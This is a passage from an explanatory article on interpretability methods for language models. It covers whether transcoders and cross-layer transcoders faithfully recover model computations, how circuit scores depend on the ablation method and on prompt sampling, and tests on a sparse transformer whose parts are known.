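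Those other features also tended to change when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random starting point. Of a million features in the largest transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run, and almost half of those were copies of neurons. Olah's point about side effects means a score of 0.3 isn't necessarily a failure. But a feature that depends on the random starting point is a poor candidate for a step the original model takes.

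Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a rival replacement by keeping only the MLP's most active neurons and applying a simple learned correction to their combined output. It reproduced the layer's output less accurately than the transcoder did, but it kept the model's final predictions closer to the original's. Some of what a transcoder learns must therefore improve its reconstruction score without affecting the model's behavior. Transcoders may still reveal things that neurons don't, since they had features for specific word pairs that no single neuron represented. The Jacobian results concern only very small changes, and the researchers didn't test whether the transcoders respond correctly to larger interventions.

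### Two steps turned into one

The tiny network in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, whose inputs are each 1 or −1, shows how a transcoder can leave out a whole step. The researchers set the network's weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

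If a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1. If they are the other way round, f is 1, and if a and b are equal, both units are 0. Units g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The team trained a per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced every layer's output perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second-layer feature read e, f, g and h, as the network does. The cross-layer version replaced the network's two-step calculation with a lookup table. Its second-layer features were never active, and eight first-layer features produced all the outputs. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four detected a matching pair and canceled the corresponding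 values.

Intervening on e would reveal the difference. When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the values of e, g and i are all 1. If an experimenter sets e to 0 before the second layer runs, the network computes ReLU(1 − 1), and i becomes 0. In the transcoder, the first-layer features compute i directly from the inputs, so i stays at 1.

The sparsity penalty favors the lookup table because a two-step explanation needs at least one active feature in each layer, while the lookup table needs only one when the answer is true. Giving a feature extra outputs adds little to the penalty. A feature that writes with equal strength to 16 layers has a combined output size only four times that of a feature that writes to one layer, because the size grows with the square root of the number of layers. Sixteen separate features would incur sixteen times the penalty of one. The tanh reduces the penalty for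 extra outputs further, and in transcoders that only limit the number of active features, extra outputs add no penalty.

Letting features write to several layers can make circuits shorter and easier to read, because language models often repeat or strengthen the same information in layer after layer. When Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer.

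But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, their cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here.

Skipped steps could matter in an audit. Suppose the bank uses a language model that estimates an applicant's income from their postcode, then refuses applicants whose estimated income is low. A cross-layer graph might show the postcode leading directly to the refusal. The auditor would correctly report that postcodes matter, but an engineer fixing the model wouldn't know that the income estimate was the part to change.

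### Evidence from real language models

Nobody knows the true steps in a real language model, so the same study looked for indirect signs of skipping. If cross-layer transcoders move work into early features, the early layers should have more active features than the later ones. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way on the same data had active features spread about evenly across layers.

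For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers measured which layers contributed most to the model's top prediction. Their write-up gives both 45 and 60 as the number of prompts used. In circuits built with the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers, while in those built with the per-layer transcoder it built up steadily through the model. The two transcoders came from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of this contrast.

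Later results from a larger model only partly support the theory. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The transcoder had 360 active features per token, an average of ten per layer, and their division among layers was learned in training. Layer 3 received 13.8, although its output was easy to reproduce, and the last layer received only 0.9. Both numbers fit the idea that early features help reproduce the outputs of later layers. But layer 16, in the middle of the model, received the most, 14.4, and its outputs were the hardest to reproduce. The extreme concentration in GPT-2's first layer is therefore not a general rule.

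Zhuo and colleagues also report their transcoder gives more complete circuits. Their scores measure how much of the influence in a graph passes through features instead of error terms. The lookup table for the two XORs has no error terms, so it would get a perfect score even though it leaves out a step. A higher score means less of the computation is left unexplained, but the explanation could still be wrong.

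The most concrete case in the cross-layer study comes from the MIT license, a standard text attached to much software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". In the per-layer circuit, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs. The second group also responds outside licenses. It was active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Reversing these features changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in a license the researchers made up.

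The team could not find a counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder's circuit connected the answer mostly to features in the first two layers, and many of those features only identify a token. An analyst who saw only the per-layer circuit would conclude that the model combines general grammar with some memory of the license, while one who saw only the cross-layer circuit would conclude that the model recites the license from memory.

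One reader objected that the example might show only that a particular transcoder had missed a particular feature. Lange answered that this was the point, because the training objective makes such misses likely. The team had also proposed penalizing a feature's outputs to each layer separately, so that writing to many layers would incur a larger penalty. Another reader had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. If that result holds up, either the proposed fix is too weak or the low penalty for writing to many layers isn't the main cause.

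The researchers concede that the cross-layer circuit could be correct and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder. Intervening on the verb features does change the output, which is some evidence that the step is real. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an intervention can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed. The two circuits can't both be complete accounts of how the model continues the license, and there is no known correct circuit to compare them with.

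In a preliminary check of two other cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the features that relied most on writing to later layers were the least similar to the model's own neurons. That fits the worry about skipped steps, although a feature could describe something real without resembling any one neuron.

### One language model as a stand-in for another

People outside an AI company usually have no access to its models' activations, so some study an open model instead and hope the findings apply to the company's models. Chlenski and colleagues, at Meta, tested how well this works with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The results show how agreement on answers relates to agreement on reasons, though they don't measure how faithful transcoders are.

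The main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a collection of passages with yes-or-no questions. For each question, the researchers recorded how strongly each model favored "yes" over "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much this preference changed. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to the other's results explains. The table gives the median over all pairs.

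| Questions included | Agreement on predictions (r²) | Agreement on which sentences mattered (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The first row suggests that models agree on answers much more than on the reasons for them. Random variation in the measurements doesn't explain the gap, since repeating them gave an r² of at least 0.913. But much of the 0.718 arises because the questions fall into two groups. Two competent models will both lean toward "yes" on one group and "no" on the other, which produces a high correlation even if their confidence on individual questions is barely related. Within a single group, the gap nearly disappears, and when both models are right,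 it reverses.

The last two rows also need care, because keeping only questions that both models get right removes most of the variation in their predictions, which tends to lower r² by itself. So the table doesn't establish that models generally agree more on reasons than on answers either. It shows that a pooled fidelity score can mean something completely different depending on which cases are included. When single words were deleted instead of sentences, the pooled gap was wider, at 0.719 against 0.168.

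Attention patterns were a poor guide to how deletions affected the models. The open models attended to very similar parts of the text, with a median r² of 0.904, but the attention in one model accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in how deletions affected another. Matching attention patterns might well mislead an analyst into thinking that two models worked alike. A simple deletion test, which needs no access to the models' internals, would have been much more informative.

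An auditor could still use an open model to identify cases where its explanation is likely to apply to another model. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5 14B's answer, that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. On the other two thirds of questions, the figure was 47%. The study covers only tasks with a few fixed answers, and deleting a sentence can leave an unnatural passage, so these numbers may not apply to open-ended writing.

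### Scores that depend on the method

Disagreements between circuits can come from the test method as well as from the language model or the transcoder. In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit's score can depend heavily on how an experimenter disables everything outside it. One of their examples was the GPT-2 circuit for naming the recipient in a sentence. Its discoverers had replaced the outputs of the attention heads outside the circuit with averages, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues replaced the connections outside the circuit instead, the score rose to nearly 150%, meaning the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Some individual prompts scored above 10,000%.

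Another circuit was for recalling which sport an athlete plays. Its score fell to zero when the experimenters replaced the values outside it with values from other prompts instead of with averages. A value from a prompt about a different athlete can push the model toward that athlete's sport, while an average mostly removes information.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of method partly determines what is being tested. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero tests whether the circuit can do the whole task, including working out that a name should come next. Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages from similar prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. A circuit could pass one test and fail the other without contradiction. The certified claims about circuits from He and colleagues avoid some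 of this confusion because each one specifies the intervention in advance.

Circuits also change with the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters, on three simple language tasks. They drew 100 random samples from the same set of prompts and repeated the search on each. Pairs of the resulting circuits shared, on average, only 56% of their combined connections. When they reworded the prompts instead, the overlap was 80%.

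Part of the instability comes from the language model. In GPT-2, the exact effect of a typical connection varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The popular shortcut for estimating these effects increased the variation, often to more than the average.

The search settings mattered even more. On the task of completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, one group of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections in a Llama model, and another gave one with 10. The two circuits shared only about three connections, although their error rates were similar. Each disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the inputs, which is too often for either to be a good explanation. On the task of naming a recipient, the circuits did worse, giving a different output from the Llama model on 69% to 82% of inputs.

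The results are therefore weak evidence that language models have many accurate circuits, but strong evidence against trusting a circuit from a single search. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the search on resampled data and report how much the circuit changes. This would reveal a circuit that depends on a lucky sample, but not the shortcut in the cross-layer transcoder, because training could produce that shortcut every time.

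### A language model with known parts

These disputes would be easier to settle if someone knew the true steps in a language model. The steps are known in small networks built by hand, but those networks don't process ordinary text. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes something in between, a five-layer language model that writes simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but uses only eight at a time. This pushes each neuron to specialize, so most have a meaning people can recognize, such as loud noises or the moral of a story. The researchers also know exactly which neurons produced any given MLP output.

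A transcoder trained on one layer, with as many features as the layer has neurons and the same number active at once, had a reconstruction error of only 1%. What each neuron adds to the output had an average similarity of 0.709 to the closest match among the transcoder's features, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the layer's output from that output without using the layer's input, had an error of 3.8% and a similarity of 0.465.

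Training the transcoder to predict a layer's output from its input helped to recover the model's real parts. But even with almost perfect reconstruction and the right number of features, the transcoder's parts were noticeably different from the model's. Recovering the parts of an ordinary language model is harder, because nobody knows how many features the transcoder should have.

This test covered a single layer, so it doesn't show whether a cross-layer transcoder would skip steps in the same model. Researchers could find out, since they can inspect and switch off the neurons involved. But even knowing the model's parts, they would still have to work out what algorithm those parts implement. For large models such as Claude or Gemini, nobody has even a reliable list of the parts. Researchers can test individual links in a replacement model by intervening on the original, but they can't measure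 how much of the whole circuit is right.
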